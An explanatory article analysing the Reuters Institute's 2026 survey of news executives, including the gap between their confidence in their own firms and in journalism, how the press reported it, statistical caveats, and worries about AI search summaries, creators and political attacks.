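# Why media leaders trust their own firms more than journalism: the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey

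## What the survey asked and what it found

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, publishes a yearly report on what the people who run news organisations expect from the year ahead. For the latest edition, *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, 280 editors, chief executives and other senior managers answered a long questionnaire. Of these, 38% were confident about the prospects of journalism, while 53% were confident about the prospects of their own company.

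In the 2026 survey, 38% of respondents were confident in journalism and 53% were confident in their own firms. The difference, called the confidence gap, was 15 percentage points. In relative terms, 53% is about two-fifths more than 38%.

### The Institute and its report

The Reuters Institute is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. It opened in 2006, growing out of an older fellowship programme, and still brings mid-career journalists to Oxford. It also runs leadership programmes for editors and executives and publishes research on the news media. The institute says it is named after its core funder, the Thomson Reuters Foundation, and it is not part of the Reuters news agency.

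Its largest funder, however, is Google. The Institute turned over about £3.9 million in the academic year 2024–25, and it lists only one contributor of more than £1 million: the Google News Initiative, which supports news organisations. YouTube, which Google owns, gave between £200,000 and £500,000, as did the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Google's money pays for the Digital News Report, a large annual survey of news audiences, and the Digital News Project, the series that includes the predictions reports. The Reuters Institute's *Google News Initiative, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support* puts the grant for the year to August 2026 at $2.07 million. Google has since agreed to another year at $2.16 million, according to the Institute's *Google, YouTube and Oxford University agree to extension of support*.

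Google's funding matters because changes to its search engine were high among the respondents' worries. But the Thomson Reuters Foundation is the only funder with a role in the Institute's governance, and the 2026 report contains a good deal that is unfavourable to Google, including a fall of a third within a year in Google search referrals (visits to a news site that come from a click in a search engine).

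Nic Newman wrote the 2026 edition alone. He helped found the BBC News website in the 1990s, was lead author of the Digital News Report from 2012 to 2025, and has produced a predictions report for almost twenty years, the last ten for the Institute. He also advises news companies, the industry the report covers. Oxford's research archive dates the report, *Journalism and technology trends and predictions 2026* (Newman, 2026), to 12 January 2026.

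In an interview about the report on the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast*, Newman said that every year he asks industry leaders what they think will happen, where they will place their "big bets" and what they are worried about. Most of the report covers which formats and platforms publishers will put effort into, how they will use AI and where they hope to find revenue. Very little of it is about the confidence questions. Newman also cautions that a report of this kind contains a significant element of speculation.

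### Who answered

The survey was online and closed, which means that only people with an invitation could take part. It ran from 18 November to 20 December 2025, so the answers about "the year ahead" are forecasts for 2026 that respondents made in the last weeks of 2025. (The podcast transcript has 218 respondents, evidently a mishearing of 280.)

The Reuters Institute invited people in senior editorial, commercial or product posts who were responsible for some part of their company's digital or wider strategy. The 280 who replied included 64 editors-in-chief, 64 chief executives or managing directors, and 51 heads of digital or innovation. The rest held other senior posts, such as director of product. Just over half (52%) worked for organisations with a background in print, 22% for companies that began online, 19% for broadcasters, and about 7% for news agencies and other media. Respondents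 came from 51 countries and territories, including Kenya, Vietnam, Uruguay and Egypt, but most were from the UK, elsewhere in Europe, or the US.

Researchers call this a strategic sample because the Institute invited people for the posts they held rather than drawing names at random. Newman writes that the results "reflect this strategic group of select industry leaders, not a representative sample". The 38% therefore describes only these 280 people, not all news executives, still less journalists. The usual margin of error, which would be about six points either way for a random sample of this size, does not apply because it measures only the chance variation in random sampling.

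The survey has other limits. The percentages count people rather than companies, so the head of product at a small website counts as much as the chief executive of a national newspaper group. Newman does not say how many people he invited, so readers cannot tell whether those who replied were more optimistic than those who did not. The sample also includes many publishers from richer countries, which may explain part of the confidence gap. The survey is valuable mainly because the respondents draw up their companies' plans and budgets, and their expectations are likely to affect what they do.

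### The two questions and the answers

The question on journalism reads, "To what extent are you confident about journalism's prospects in the year ahead?" The question on the respondent's own firm replaces "journalism's prospects" with "your company's business prospects". *Journalism and Technology Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025) printed both in full. In the 2026 edition, Newman compares the new results directly with earlier ones, which implies that he kept the wording.

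Neither question comes with definitions. A respondent could take journalism's prospects to mean its income, freedom, quality or public standing, in one country or everywhere. The question on the company is narrower because it is specifically about business.

Newman reports that 38% of respondents were confident about journalism, 44% were neutral and 18% were not confident. If all 280 answered, that is roughly 106, 123 and 50 people. The true counts may be slightly lower, because not everyone answered every question. Over 90% of participants answered most questions, and 268 answered the one on search traffic.

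In the survey, 53% of respondents, or about 148 people, were confident about their own business. Newman did not publish how the other 47% divided between neutral and not confident. A year earlier, Newman and Cherubini had published the full split for this question, with 56% confident, 32% neutral and 12% not confident. The closest the 2026 edition comes is a remark in its chapter on business models that many executives are confident about their business and "a significant number are not". That could refer to the whole 47% or only to those who answered that they were not confident.

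Only the confident share was published for the company question, so the confidence gap leaves out respondents who were worried. Fewer executives may have been negative about their own firm than about journalism, as in the previous year. But the 2026 figures would also be consistent with more people being confident about their own company than about journalism and more being worried about it too, with fewer in the middle. The previous year's split makes the first possibility more likely but doesn't confirm it for 2026.

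The Irish Times' *Media's to-do list for 2026 looks more daunting than ever* (2026), a column on the report, described media executives as "generally pessimistic" about the future of the industry, citing the 38% who were confident. "Pessimistic" is a loose description of the result, since 44% gave neutral answers and 18% gave negative ones.

Calculating a net score, as Newman often does for the survey's other questions, gives the same impression. That score is the share of respondents planning more of something minus the share planning less. Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting scored +91, for example, and service journalism (such as consumer guides and health tips) scored −42. The same subtraction for confidence in journalism, 38 minus 18, gives +20. That is a weak positive result, and it would be odd to call it negative.

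Newman's own phrase, "continued low confidence", fits the numbers better than the column's reading does. About 62% of respondents did not say they were confident about journalism, but fewer than one in five said they were not confident. The column's reading has some support, since "neutral" is a lukewarm answer from people who lead the industry, and many of the written comments Newman quotes are about threats. But people can answer "neutral" without being pessimists, because they expect a mixed year or think the year is impossible to predict.

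### How many people gave different answers

The same 280 people received both questions, but Newman published the totals for each question separately, without showing how individuals combined their answers. The two headline figures therefore don't establish that many executives are sure of their own company and doubtful about everyone else's.

Between 15% and 53% of respondents, or about 42 to 148 people, were confident in their own firm without being confident in journalism. The minimum is 15% because 53% were confident in their firm, and at most 38% could have been confident in both. The share could be as high as 53% if nobody was confident in both, which is possible because the two percentages add up to less than 100%.

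The table shows both extremes and a middle case in which the two answers were unrelated, so that people confident about journalism were just as likely as others to be confident about their firm.

| Share of respondents | Greatest possible overlap | Answers unrelated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about both | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Confident about own firm only | 15% | 33% | 53% |
| Confident about journalism only | 0% | 18% | 38% |
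| Confident about neither | 47% | 29% | 9% |

All three columns give the same published totals and the same 15-point gap, but they describe very different groups of people. With the greatest overlap, 85% of respondents were confident in both journalism and their own company or in neither, and about 42 people account for the whole gap. With no overlap, 91% were confident in one but not the other, and a large minority were confident in journalism but not in their own company, the opposite of the supposedly typical view.

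The last column is hard to believe. People whose company is doing well probably find it easier to be hopeful about journalism too, and optimistic people tend to give optimistic answers to both questions. If so, the true figure for "own firm only" is below the middle column's 33%, and perhaps not far above 15%. This is a judgement about how people usually answer such questions, and nothing Newman published tests it.

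Some respondents may have been confident about their firm and *not confident*, rather than neutral, about journalism. This group can be at most 18% of respondents, because only 18% said they were not confident about journalism. It could also be empty. The totals Newman reported would be the same if everyone who was confident about journalism was also confident about their firm, and the 15% of respondents who were confident only about their firm were all neutral about journalism.

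Saying more would require respondent-level data, which keeps each person's two answers together. Each question had three possible replies, so there are nine combinations, and counting the people in each would replace the range of 15% to 53% with a single number and recover the missing split on the company question. If the data also included each respondent's type of company and country, they would show where the people who trusted only their own firm worked. A group of forty-odd executives, most of them at prosperous subscription newspapers, would need a different explanation from half the sample spread across every kind of publisher.

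## Was the 2026 report more downbeat than earlier ones?

An Irish Times column on Tuesday 20 January 2026, eight days after the report came out, described it as "even more downbeat than some of its predecessors". The writer was probably Hugh Linehan, whose media column usually appears in the paper on Tuesdays. The survey figures support this modest claim. Executives were less confident about both journalism and their own firms than in 2020, 2021 or 2022. But both figures were only three points lower than in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and executives were more confident about their own firms than in 2023.

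### The column's argument

The columnist cites a 22-point fall in confidence in journalism over four years as evidence of decline. The columnist calls executives' greater hope for their own companies "only to be expected", because leaders who think they are doomed to fail are unlikely to last long. This is an argument about selection, since the pessimists would have lost or left their posts before the survey reached them.

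Most of the column is about strategy rather than mood. The columnist argues that publishers are pursuing conflicting aims. They want to invest in distinctive human reporting while automating everything else, and to promote individual journalists while keeping the credibility of an institution. They also want to tailor their articles to AI platforms that may never send them many readers.

The evidence is strongest for the conflict over promoting individual journalists. About three-quarters of the executives planned to encourage their journalists to behave more like online creators, while 39% were worried about losing talent to the creator economy. If a publisher makes a journalist famous, that journalist can leave and take the audience along. *News Publishers Look to Video and Creator Partnerships to Fend Off AI-Led* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) repeats an example from Newman's report, in which viewing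 of the Washington Post's YouTube channel "Washington Post Universe" collapsed after its main journalist left to start a separate news business.

The columnist points out that Google sends news sites about 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT, which accounts for 0.02% of referrals. At that level, writing for chatbots can't replace lost search traffic, although a publisher might still invest a little in it in case that traffic grows. Investing in reporting is compatible with automating other work, since savings on production can pay for reporters. Newman is more hopeful about this than the columnist. GXpress' *Journalism on the move, downwards; media looking up* quotes him calling the re-engineering of news companies for AI "a delicate balancing act" that could bring greater efficiency and more engaging journalism.

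Publishers already had conflicting plans for technology platforms a year earlier. According to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2025* (2025), 74% of executives were worried about losing traffic from search engines, where AI-generated summaries were a growing concern. Yet many of them planned to put more effort into their relationships with AI platforms such as ChatGPT and Perplexity (a net score of +56). On technology platforms in general, 31% wanted to cut ties and 31% wanted to strengthen them. The columnist's criticism of publishers' strategy may be fair, but it also applies to 2025, so it doesn't show that 2026 was a gloomier year.

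### How other outlets read the figures

Other outlets reported the same results in quite different tones. Cross-Kovoor wrote in the trade publication VideoWeek that publishers were "still showing a healthy dose of optimism" despite widespread concern about the industry as a whole. The article gives both headline figures and adds that the 53% for publishers' confidence in their own firms was similar to the previous year's. GXpress's headline had journalism going "downwards" and media "looking up", which is too cheerful about media because that confidence had slipped slightly.

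The Bonn Institute's *3 questions for ... Nic Newman* (2026), an interview by a German journalism organisation, emphasises pessimism. According to its introduction, only one in three media executives view 2026 positively, and the first question to Newman is about the reasons for "widespread pessimism". But the survey's figure is 38%, which is closer to two in five, and it refers to journalism's prospects. More than half of the executives were positive about 2026 for their own business.

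MediaPost's commentary *The Plight Of Publishers* (2026), subtitled "Faith In The Future Has Plummeted", makes the decline look much more sudden than it was. It wrongly states that confidence in journalism fell to 38% "from 60% in 2025". The 60% figure is from 2022, and the 2025 figure was 41%, so confidence fell by three points in a year rather than 22.

The 38% figure for confidence in journalism is the lowest since at least 2020, though the figure for 2023 is missing. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication on the news business, reported that confidence was at an all-time low, and Schonauer (2026) repeated this in *Media Watch*, a news digest, but the comparable figures begin only in 2020. Newman had already been writing the Institute's reports for several years by then. His 2020 report has a heading that calls the business outlook "More Positive than for Years", but it gives no earlier percentages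 for either question.

### The results since 2020

The table shows the share of confident executives in each edition. A dash means the result isn't in the Institute's summary or opening chapter for that year.

| Edition | Own-firm confidence | Confidence in journalism | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 73% | 46% | 27 points |
| 2021 | 73% | 53% | 20 points |
| 2022 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
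| 2023 | 44% | – | – |
| 2024 | – | 47% | – |
| 2025 | 56% | 41% | 15 points |
| 2026 | 53% | 38% | 15 points |

The gap between the two answers existed well before 2026, and in 2020 it was almost twice as wide. *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2020* (2020), the Reuters Institute's summary of that year's findings, has "There's a confidence gap in the industry" as its first heading. Newman called the 73% "surprisingly upbeat" and attributed it to publishers' growing income from readers and new lines of business. In the full report, the Reuters Institute cited the New York Times, which had 4.9 million subscribers and was almost halfway to its target, and the Guardian, which had returned to profit after years of heavy losses. The same executives worried about the decline of local news and about political and economic pressure on reporters.

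In 2020, only 46% of respondents from public service broadcasters were confident about their own organisation, compared with 73% of all respondents. Their confidence in their own organisation was no higher than the whole sample's confidence in journalism. Many of these broadcasters were losing viewers to streaming services, and several countries, including Denmark, Australia and the UK, had recently cut the broadcasters' budgets or were about to.

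A year later, in the middle of the pandemic, Newman told a Reuters Institute podcast that he had expected "a huge amount of gloom and doom", but he didn't find it. *Media trends survey* (Tobitt, 2021) reported that 73% were confident about their own company and 6% were not, while confidence in journalism had risen from 46% to 53%. Newman attributed the rise to record audiences, which showed that the public valued reliable information. He also thought the pandemic had removed some obstacles to change inside news companies.

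Both measures reached their highest point in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2022* (2022), when the business was doing unusually well. Revenue had grown over the previous year at 59% of respondents' companies and fallen at only 8%, which Newman called one of the survey's biggest surprises. Digital advertising worldwide had grown by 30% in 2021, the fastest rate on record. The columnist's remark that these reports have "for a long time now" shown an industry beset by threats does not fit the 2020 to 2022 editions very well. Those editions described threats, but each time Newman also found more confidence or more revenue growth than he had expected.

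Own-firm confidence fell 31 points in one year to 44% in the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2023* (2023), by far the largest change in the series. Another 37% of respondents were uncertain and 19% had low confidence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had set off an energy crisis and high inflation, advertisers were cutting back, and the price of paper had doubled in some cases. Even the optimists expected layoffs and other cuts. On this measure, the 2023 report was clearly more downbeat than the 2026 report, in which own-firm confidence was nine points higher.

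Confidence in journalism fell at each reading, from 60% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. Both measures ended 22 points below their 2022 levels, but own-firm confidence had dropped sharply and then partly recovered. An explanation of the 2026 result has to account for these different trends as well as the gap between the two measures.

The 2022 report gives two figures for own-firm confidence. Newman puts it at 75% in the summary, but writes in the main text that 73% were optimistic about the year ahead. If the lower figure is right, the gap between own-firm confidence and confidence in journalism was 13 points in 2022, and own-firm confidence fell 20 points by 2026. It would also have been the same in three successive surveys before dropping in 2023.

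### The missing results for 2023 and 2024

The published material for 2023 leads with executives' confidence in their own business (44%), while the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2024* (2024) leads with their confidence in journalism (47%). A reader comparing the two summaries could easily mistake these figures for answers to the same question.

At least one press report seems to have confused confidence in journalism with confidence in companies. Maher and Ponsford (2024), in *News media trends for 2024*, an article for the trade publication Press Gazette, open by stating that less than half of news leaders were confident about "their company's prospects" for the second year running. They then give the 47% for journalism and describe it as broadly in line with the previous year's figure. If that earlier figure was the 44% for companies, the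 two measure different things and don't show that confidence was stable.

The Institute's own comparison for the following year is also hard to interpret. The 2025 edition calls the 56% figure for executives' confidence in their own firms "a significant jump on last year's figure" but doesn't give the earlier figure. Executives may have answered the company question for 2024, with a result well below 56%. Or the Institute may have compared the 56% with the 47% for journalism, which would be the same mistake Press Gazette made.

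The missing figures matter because the confidence gap may have shrunk or even reversed in those years. If confidence in journalism fell evenly between 2022 and 2024, it was about 53% or 54% in 2023, some ten points higher than executives' confidence in their own firms. Inflation was directly hurting their budgets at the time. If own-firm confidence was around 50% in 2024, the gap that year was only about three points.

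Both calculations rest on guesses, and confidence in journalism could have dipped as sharply in 2023 as confidence in business did. Still, the gap could have closed during the downturn and reopened as publishers' finances improved, even though it was 15 points in 2022, 2025 and 2026. The original results for the two missing questions, if executives answered them, would show whether it did.

### The choice of starting year

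In both the 2025 and 2026 editions, Newman measured the decline in confidence in journalism from 2022, and most of the press followed him. But confidence was at its highest in the series in 2022, so measuring from any other year gives a smaller fall.

The choice of starting year also affects how the two declines compare. Between 2022 and 2026, leaders' confidence in their own companies and in journalism both fell by 22 points. Since 2020, however, confidence in their own companies has fallen by 20 points and confidence in journalism by only 8. Leaders were already doubtful about journalism in 2020, and most of the confidence they have lost since then has been in their own companies. This differs from the popular account of the 2026 survey, in which leaders have lost faith in journalism but remain fairly hopeful about their own companies.

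The gap between executives' confidence in their own firms and their confidence in journalism narrowed from 27 to 15 points between 2020 and 2022. It narrowed because their confidence in journalism rose by 14 points, while their confidence in their own firms barely changed. These figures don't support the idea that executives have increasingly set their own firms apart from a failing profession.

In relative terms, the gap was widest in 2020 but has grown since 2022. The number of executives confident about their own firm was 59% larger than the number confident about journalism in 2020, 25% larger in 2022 and 39% larger in 2026. The gap was 15 percentage points in both 2022 and 2026, but it was larger in relative terms in 2026 because a smaller share of executives were confident about journalism.

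It is better to give both 2020 and 2022 as starting points. The 2022 survey is easier to compare with the 2026 one because each covered about 50 countries, whereas the 2020 survey covered 32, most of them European. The wording has also changed slightly since 2020. The company question then asked about "your company's prospects", and by 2025 it included the word "business". The 73% in 2020 combined those who were "confident or very confident". But the 2022 baseline reflects an exceptional year for revenue, and a reader who sees only the fall from 60% to 38% will probably assume that 60% was normal.

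### Whether confidence fell between 2025 and 2026

Both measures fell by three points in the latest year. Surveys of a few hundred people often differ by that much even when opinion hasn't changed, because different people answer each time.

For random samples, the size of this effect can be estimated from the standard error of the difference between two years. This is the square root of *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who are confident in each year and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sample sizes. Confidence in journalism was 41% of 326 people in 2025 and 38% of 280 in 2026, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, or 8 points, and it is almost the same for own-firm confidence. A fall of 3 points is well inside this margin.

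The same test gives mixed results for the longer comparisons. The 22-point falls since 2022 and the 20-point fall in own-firm confidence since 2020 are far too large to be chance. That would be true of the falls since 2022 even if only 200 people had answered that year. The 9-point fall in confidence in journalism since 2024 is just large enough to pass, but the 8-point fall since 2020 is slightly smaller than its margin of nearly 9 points and could be chance. One could therefore argue that executives were about as confident in journalism in 2026 as in 2020, and that the years around 2022 were the exception.

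Because the samples are strategic, these margins are only a rough guide. The real uncertainty could be smaller if many of the same people reply each year, because their answers would change only when their views did. Some people clearly reply repeatedly, since Newman quotes Styli Charalambous, chief executive of South Africa's Daily Maverick, in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions. But the uncertainty could also be larger, because the mix of people changes. The number of respondents rose from 233 in 2020 to 326 in 2025 and then dropped to 280.

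The mix of employers has shifted too. Broadcasters supplied 26% of respondents in 2020 and 19% in 2026, while the share from companies that began online rose from 14% to 22%. Public broadcasters were by far the least confident group in 2020, so having fewer broadcasters in the sample should have raised own-firm confidence. The effect would be less than three points even if every broadcaster in 2020 had been as gloomy as the public ones. The shift therefore can't explain the 20-point fall in own-firm confidence, which if anything would have been slightly larger without it.

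The Institute could remove most of this doubt by reporting the change separately for executives who answered in both years. That would show whether executives had changed their minds or the survey had reached different people.

### From confident to neutral

The share of executives who are confident doesn't show whether the rest are neutral or negative. For journalism, the Institute has published enough figures to track all three answers across four editions. The neutral shares for 2022 and 2025 are 100% minus the other two shares.

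| Edition | Confident | Neutral | Not confident | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 30% | 10% | +50 |
| 2024 | 47% | 41% | 12% | +35 |
| 2025 | 41% | 42% | 17% | +24 |
| 2026 | 38% | 44% | 18% | +20 |

Between 2022 and 2026 the confident share fell by 22 points. The neutral share rose by 14 points and the negative share by 8, so about two-thirds of the net movement was towards uncertainty. That is a milder change than the columnist's word "plummeted" suggests. But the negative share nearly doubled, with most of the increase coming between the 2024 and 2025 editions, when it rose from 12% to 17%. It rose by only one point in 2026.

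### What had become worse by 2026

The opinion figures hardly changed in the latest year, but some of the facts in the report were considerably worse. In the 2025 edition, executives feared losing search traffic, but data from Chartbeat, a company that measures visits to news sites, still showed steady visits from Google search. By the 2026 edition, Chartbeat had recorded a fall of a third in those visits.

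Publishers also seem less hopeful about income from AI companies. In the 2025 survey, 36% of commercial publishers expected licensing payments from technology and AI companies to be a significant source of revenue, twice as many as a year before. In 2026, 20% expected significant income from AI licensing, and another 20% expected none. The size of the drop is uncertain because the questions may have differed, and the 2025 one covered payments from technology companies in general.

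The columnist relies heavily on this kind of evidence and has a good case that the 2026 report contains worse news than the one before it. But the worse news had surprisingly little effect on executives' answers. They had seen a large fall in search traffic and expected to lose more than 40% of it within three years, yet they were almost as confident about their own firms as when that traffic was stable.

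## Why executives doubted journalism's prospects

Newman found three main worries in executives' open-ended survey comments about journalism: AI and the loss of visibility online, the news media losing touch with parts of the public, and attacks by politicians.

The published material doesn't show which worry was most common. Newman didn't publish how many people raised each one, and the worries appear in different orders in the report and in coverage of it. The Reuters Institute report's chapter on journalism starts with AI, but the summary at the front starts with politically motivated attacks and the loss of American aid. The abstract starts with the waning influence of established media. The Wire, an Indian news site, put populist politicians first and mentioned AI later.

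### How an AI answer engine costs a publisher money

An AI answer engine is a search tool or chatbot that answers a question itself instead of mainly listing links. Google was the one that mattered most to news publishers in late 2025. It began putting AI-written summaries, called "AI Overviews", above its ordinary search results in May 2024.

A reader who wants to know what is on television tonight may search Google and click on a newspaper's TV guide. The newspaper can make money from that visit by showing advertisements, earning a commission if the reader buys something through a link on the page, or selling a subscription. If Google shows a summary, its software answers the question using several web pages, possibly including the newspaper's, and the reader has no need to click. The newspaper has still paid someone to compile the guide, but earns nothing if the reader doesn't click. In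 the Reuters Institute's *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?*, a podcast about the report, Newman said that publishers' own websites are "where the monetisation happens".

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) shows roughly how large the effect may be. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages with one. But this was not an experiment. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and questions, and people who search that way may be less likely to click anyway.

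Publishers that depend on advertising lose the most money when clicks fall. Kint (2025), in *Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic*, reported that members of Digital Content Next, the American trade body that Kint runs, get 78% of their digital revenue from advertising. Lost clicks can also reduce commissions. According to Search Engine Land's *Penske Media sues Google*, Penske, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, alleged in a September 2025 lawsuit that AI Overviews had caused its commission income to fall by a third.

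Penske also alleges that publishers have no real choice about letting Google use their articles in summaries, because Google may bury them in its search results if they refuse. The European Commission opened an investigation into a similar complaint on 9 December, while the survey was still running. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a very competitive market (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*).

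### How far search traffic had fallen

The Chartbeat data in Newman's report cover 2,576 news sites, about 70% of them American or European. Visits from Google search to these sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% at the 797 American sites. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows people on their phones, fell by 21%.

Discover sends these sites more visits than search does. Google search sends them 500 times as many visits as ChatGPT, and search and Discover together send about 1,300 times as many. If those ratios hold for November 2025, the total visits Google sent to news sites fell by about a quarter over the year, which is bad but smaller than the fall from search alone.

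The starting month also makes the fall in search visits look larger. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, gives Chartbeat's longer comparison, in which search visits were down 21% since May 2023. If that figure and the 33% fall since November 2024 are both right, search visits were about 18% higher in November 2024 than in May 2023. The same calculation for the American sites gives 26%. The US presidential election was that November, and many more people than usual were probably searching for news. Some of the 33% fall may therefore be a return to normal after the election.

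Newman warns that it is unclear how much of the fall is due to AI Overviews. Google also changes how it ranks results, and it has largely kept the summaries out of searches about hard news. Publishers of lifestyle and practical content, such as weather forecasts and horoscopes, were more likely to have lost visits.

Pew's figures suggest that the summaries were only part of the cause. In March 2025, 18% of the searches in its study produced a summary. Even if summaries caused the whole difference in click rates, they would have reduced clicks across all searches by only about 7%. Newman estimates that AI Overviews appear on about 10% of American results pages, which would make the effect smaller still. But these are averages for all kinds of websites, and some publishers were more exposed. Penske claims that summaries appear on about 20% of searches that link to its sites.

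Other measurements from 2025 showed smaller declines than Chartbeat's. Kint surveyed 19 member companies over eight weeks in May and June and found median Google referrals 10% lower than a year earlier, and 7% lower for news brands. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) cites an estimate by Similarweb, which tracks web use, that worldwide search traffic had fallen 15% in a year.

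Google disputed that clicks had fallen sharply. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the year and that reports of dramatic declines relied on flawed methods. Reid gave no numbers, and the claim covers all websites, not just news sites. Reid also acknowledged that people were moving towards forums, videos and podcasts, so Google's total could hold steady while news sites lost a large share of their visits.

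### What executives expected from search

On average, respondents expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years. They answered on a slider that ran from a 100% loss to a 100% gain. A few expected to lose less than 20% of their company's search traffic, while about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. That fifth accounts for at least 15 of the 43 points, so the other four-fifths expected an average loss of no more than 35%.

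A fall of 43% in three years is about 17% a year, roughly half the rate that Chartbeat had just measured. At Chartbeat's rate of a third a year, publishers would lose 70% of their search visits in three years. The average executive therefore expected the decline to slow. That may be reasonable if the election inflated the starting point, but it would be too hopeful if Google began showing summaries for news as well.

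Jan Willem Sanders, managing director of the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money, said the pace of AI-driven change was hard to predict but that its impact would be "undeniable". Such uncertainty may be one reason "neutral" was the most common answer to the question about journalism's prospects over the next twelve months.

### Losing touch with the public

The second worry was that traditional media no longer reach some groups, particularly young people and those with little interest in news. Respondents feared that these groups would rely on social media instead and be more easily misled. Newman said on the podcast that this disconnection had been building for years.

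Much of the concern was about creators, people who build an audience under their own name on services such as YouTube and TikTok. In the survey, 70% of executives were concerned that creators were taking time and attention away from publishers' content. This is mainly a worry about publishers, since some creators are journalists themselves. Newman mentions Jim Acosta, formerly of CNN, as one who has set up on his own. If viewers follow Acosta from CNN to an independent show, CNN loses them, but they may still be watching journalism. Executives who run publishing companies may not always separate the two, so some of their doubt about journalism may be doubt about companies like their own.

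Distrust is a problem for journalists wherever they work. Newman cites a recent American poll in which most teenagers had a negative view of journalists and thought that words such as "fake", "lies" and "bias" best described their work. Many believed that journalists make up quotes and are less impartial than creators. The Institute's research has found similar attitudes in other countries and among older people.

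Publishers had also lost many of the readers who used to arrive from social media. Visits from Facebook were 43% lower than in May 2023, and visits from X were 46% lower. But most of that decline happened well before the survey. Tobitt reports that visits from Facebook rose by 9% in the year to November 2025 and visits from X by 15%.

### Attacks by politicians and the loss of American aid

Executives answered the survey when relations between politicians and the press were tense. On 28 November, ten days after the survey opened, the White House published a web page about "media bias" with a "Media Offender of the Week". The first entry accused CBS News, the Boston Globe and the Independent of misrepresentation. According to the German broadcaster DW, the page also had a "hall of shame" that sorted news stories under labels such as "lie" and "left-wing lunacy", and a leaderboard of offending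 outlets topped by the Washington Post. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, objected that the page gave a skewed picture of journalists' work and seemed designed to undermine independent reporting (*Trump administration's 'media bias' list raises alarm, CPJ says*, 2025).

Donald Trump was also suing the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and the American networks ABC and CBS had already settled with him. In Britain, a row with Trump over the BBC's editing of a speech led its director general and head of news to resign, and Trump claimed $10 billion in damages. The president of a large South American media company, unnamed in the report, said populist politicians elsewhere use the same method, calling the traditional media fake news, threatening to sue and speaking to the public directly.

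Public broadcasters also faced budget pressure. Reform UK, the AfD in Germany and the Sweden Democrats wanted to reduce the role and funding of public service media. Swiss voters were due to decide in 2026 whether to cut the licence fee by more than a third.

The sharpest funding cut came from the United States. Nieman Reports' *Lights Out* traces it to an executive order of 20 January 2025, in which Trump ended foreign aid that didn't fully match his foreign policy. The order covered $268 million that Congress had set aside for independent media and the free flow of information. A few days later, the National Endowment for Democracy, which had funded reporting in many countries alongside its other work, lost access to $240 million.

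The Reuters Institute's *Shattered by a perfect storm* reports that the $268 million was about half of all government spending on public interest journalism worldwide. Most of it went through USAID, the American aid agency, which had paid to train and support 6,200 journalists and had helped 707 news outlets.

The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, which investigates corruption across borders and passes grants on to smaller newsrooms, was one of the outlets that lost money. ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025) reports that the freeze cut the project's operating budget for the year by 29%, or more than $5 million. The project laid off a fifth of its staff, cut pay and ended almost all its grants to local and regional media.

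### Threats to income and threats to journalism's public role

Losing search traffic first reduces publishers' income, and later affects journalism's public role if they employ fewer reporters as a result. Google has mostly spared hard news, so the first pages to lose readers are often TV guides and horoscopes, which few people would consider important to democracy. But some publishers use the income from these pages to pay for reporting.

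Hostile labels can harm journalism without harming a publisher's finances. A newspaper on a White House list of offenders doesn't automatically lose advertisers or subscribers. But if enough people believe the accusation, its reporting loses influence, and reporting by newspapers that aren't on the list may too. Lawsuits harm both finances and journalism, since they cost money to fight and may discourage editors from publishing.

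Financial weakness can also make news companies politically vulnerable. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, concluded in its 2025 index that press freedom worldwide was at its worst level since the index began. It named falling revenue from advertising and readers as a main cause, because news companies that can't support themselves come to depend on governments or their supporters.

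The aid freeze was a disaster for outlets that relied on American grants, but it barely affected the budgets of large commercial newspapers. Only 18% of the publishers in the survey named philanthropic and foundation support as an important source of revenue. An executive at a prosperous company could read about newsrooms closing abroad, or about attacks on the BBC or on reporters in another country, and become less confident about journalism without changing any forecast for the company. Lost search traffic, however, should also lower the executive's confidence in the company, unless few of its readers come from search.

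### Whether the reasons explain the fall since 2022

Newman presents the three worries as reasons for the 22-point fall in confidence in journalism since the 2022 edition. The timing only partly supports this explanation. Confidence had already fallen 13 points by the 2024 edition, whose respondents answered before Google introduced AI Overviews and before Trump returned to office. It fell only three points in the later year of the aid freeze, the Chartbeat fall and the White House page.

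Gradual changes and the unusually high starting point in 2022 explain the earlier drop better. Publishers were losing visits from Facebook and younger readers throughout the period, and ChatGPT, released in late 2022, may have made executives nervous about AI well before it affected their traffic. To explain why executives were more doubtful in late 2025 than four years earlier, Newman would have to compare comments from several years, since those from a single survey can only show why executives were doubtful at the time.

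### The executives who disagreed

Some executives saw hope in the same events. Justin Stevens, director of news at the Australian public broadcaster ABC, called this "an incredible time to be in News and journalism" because the public was looking for trustworthy information. Le Quoc Minh, editor-in-chief of the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan, thought that a flood of fake news on social media made this the right moment for journalism to prove its value.

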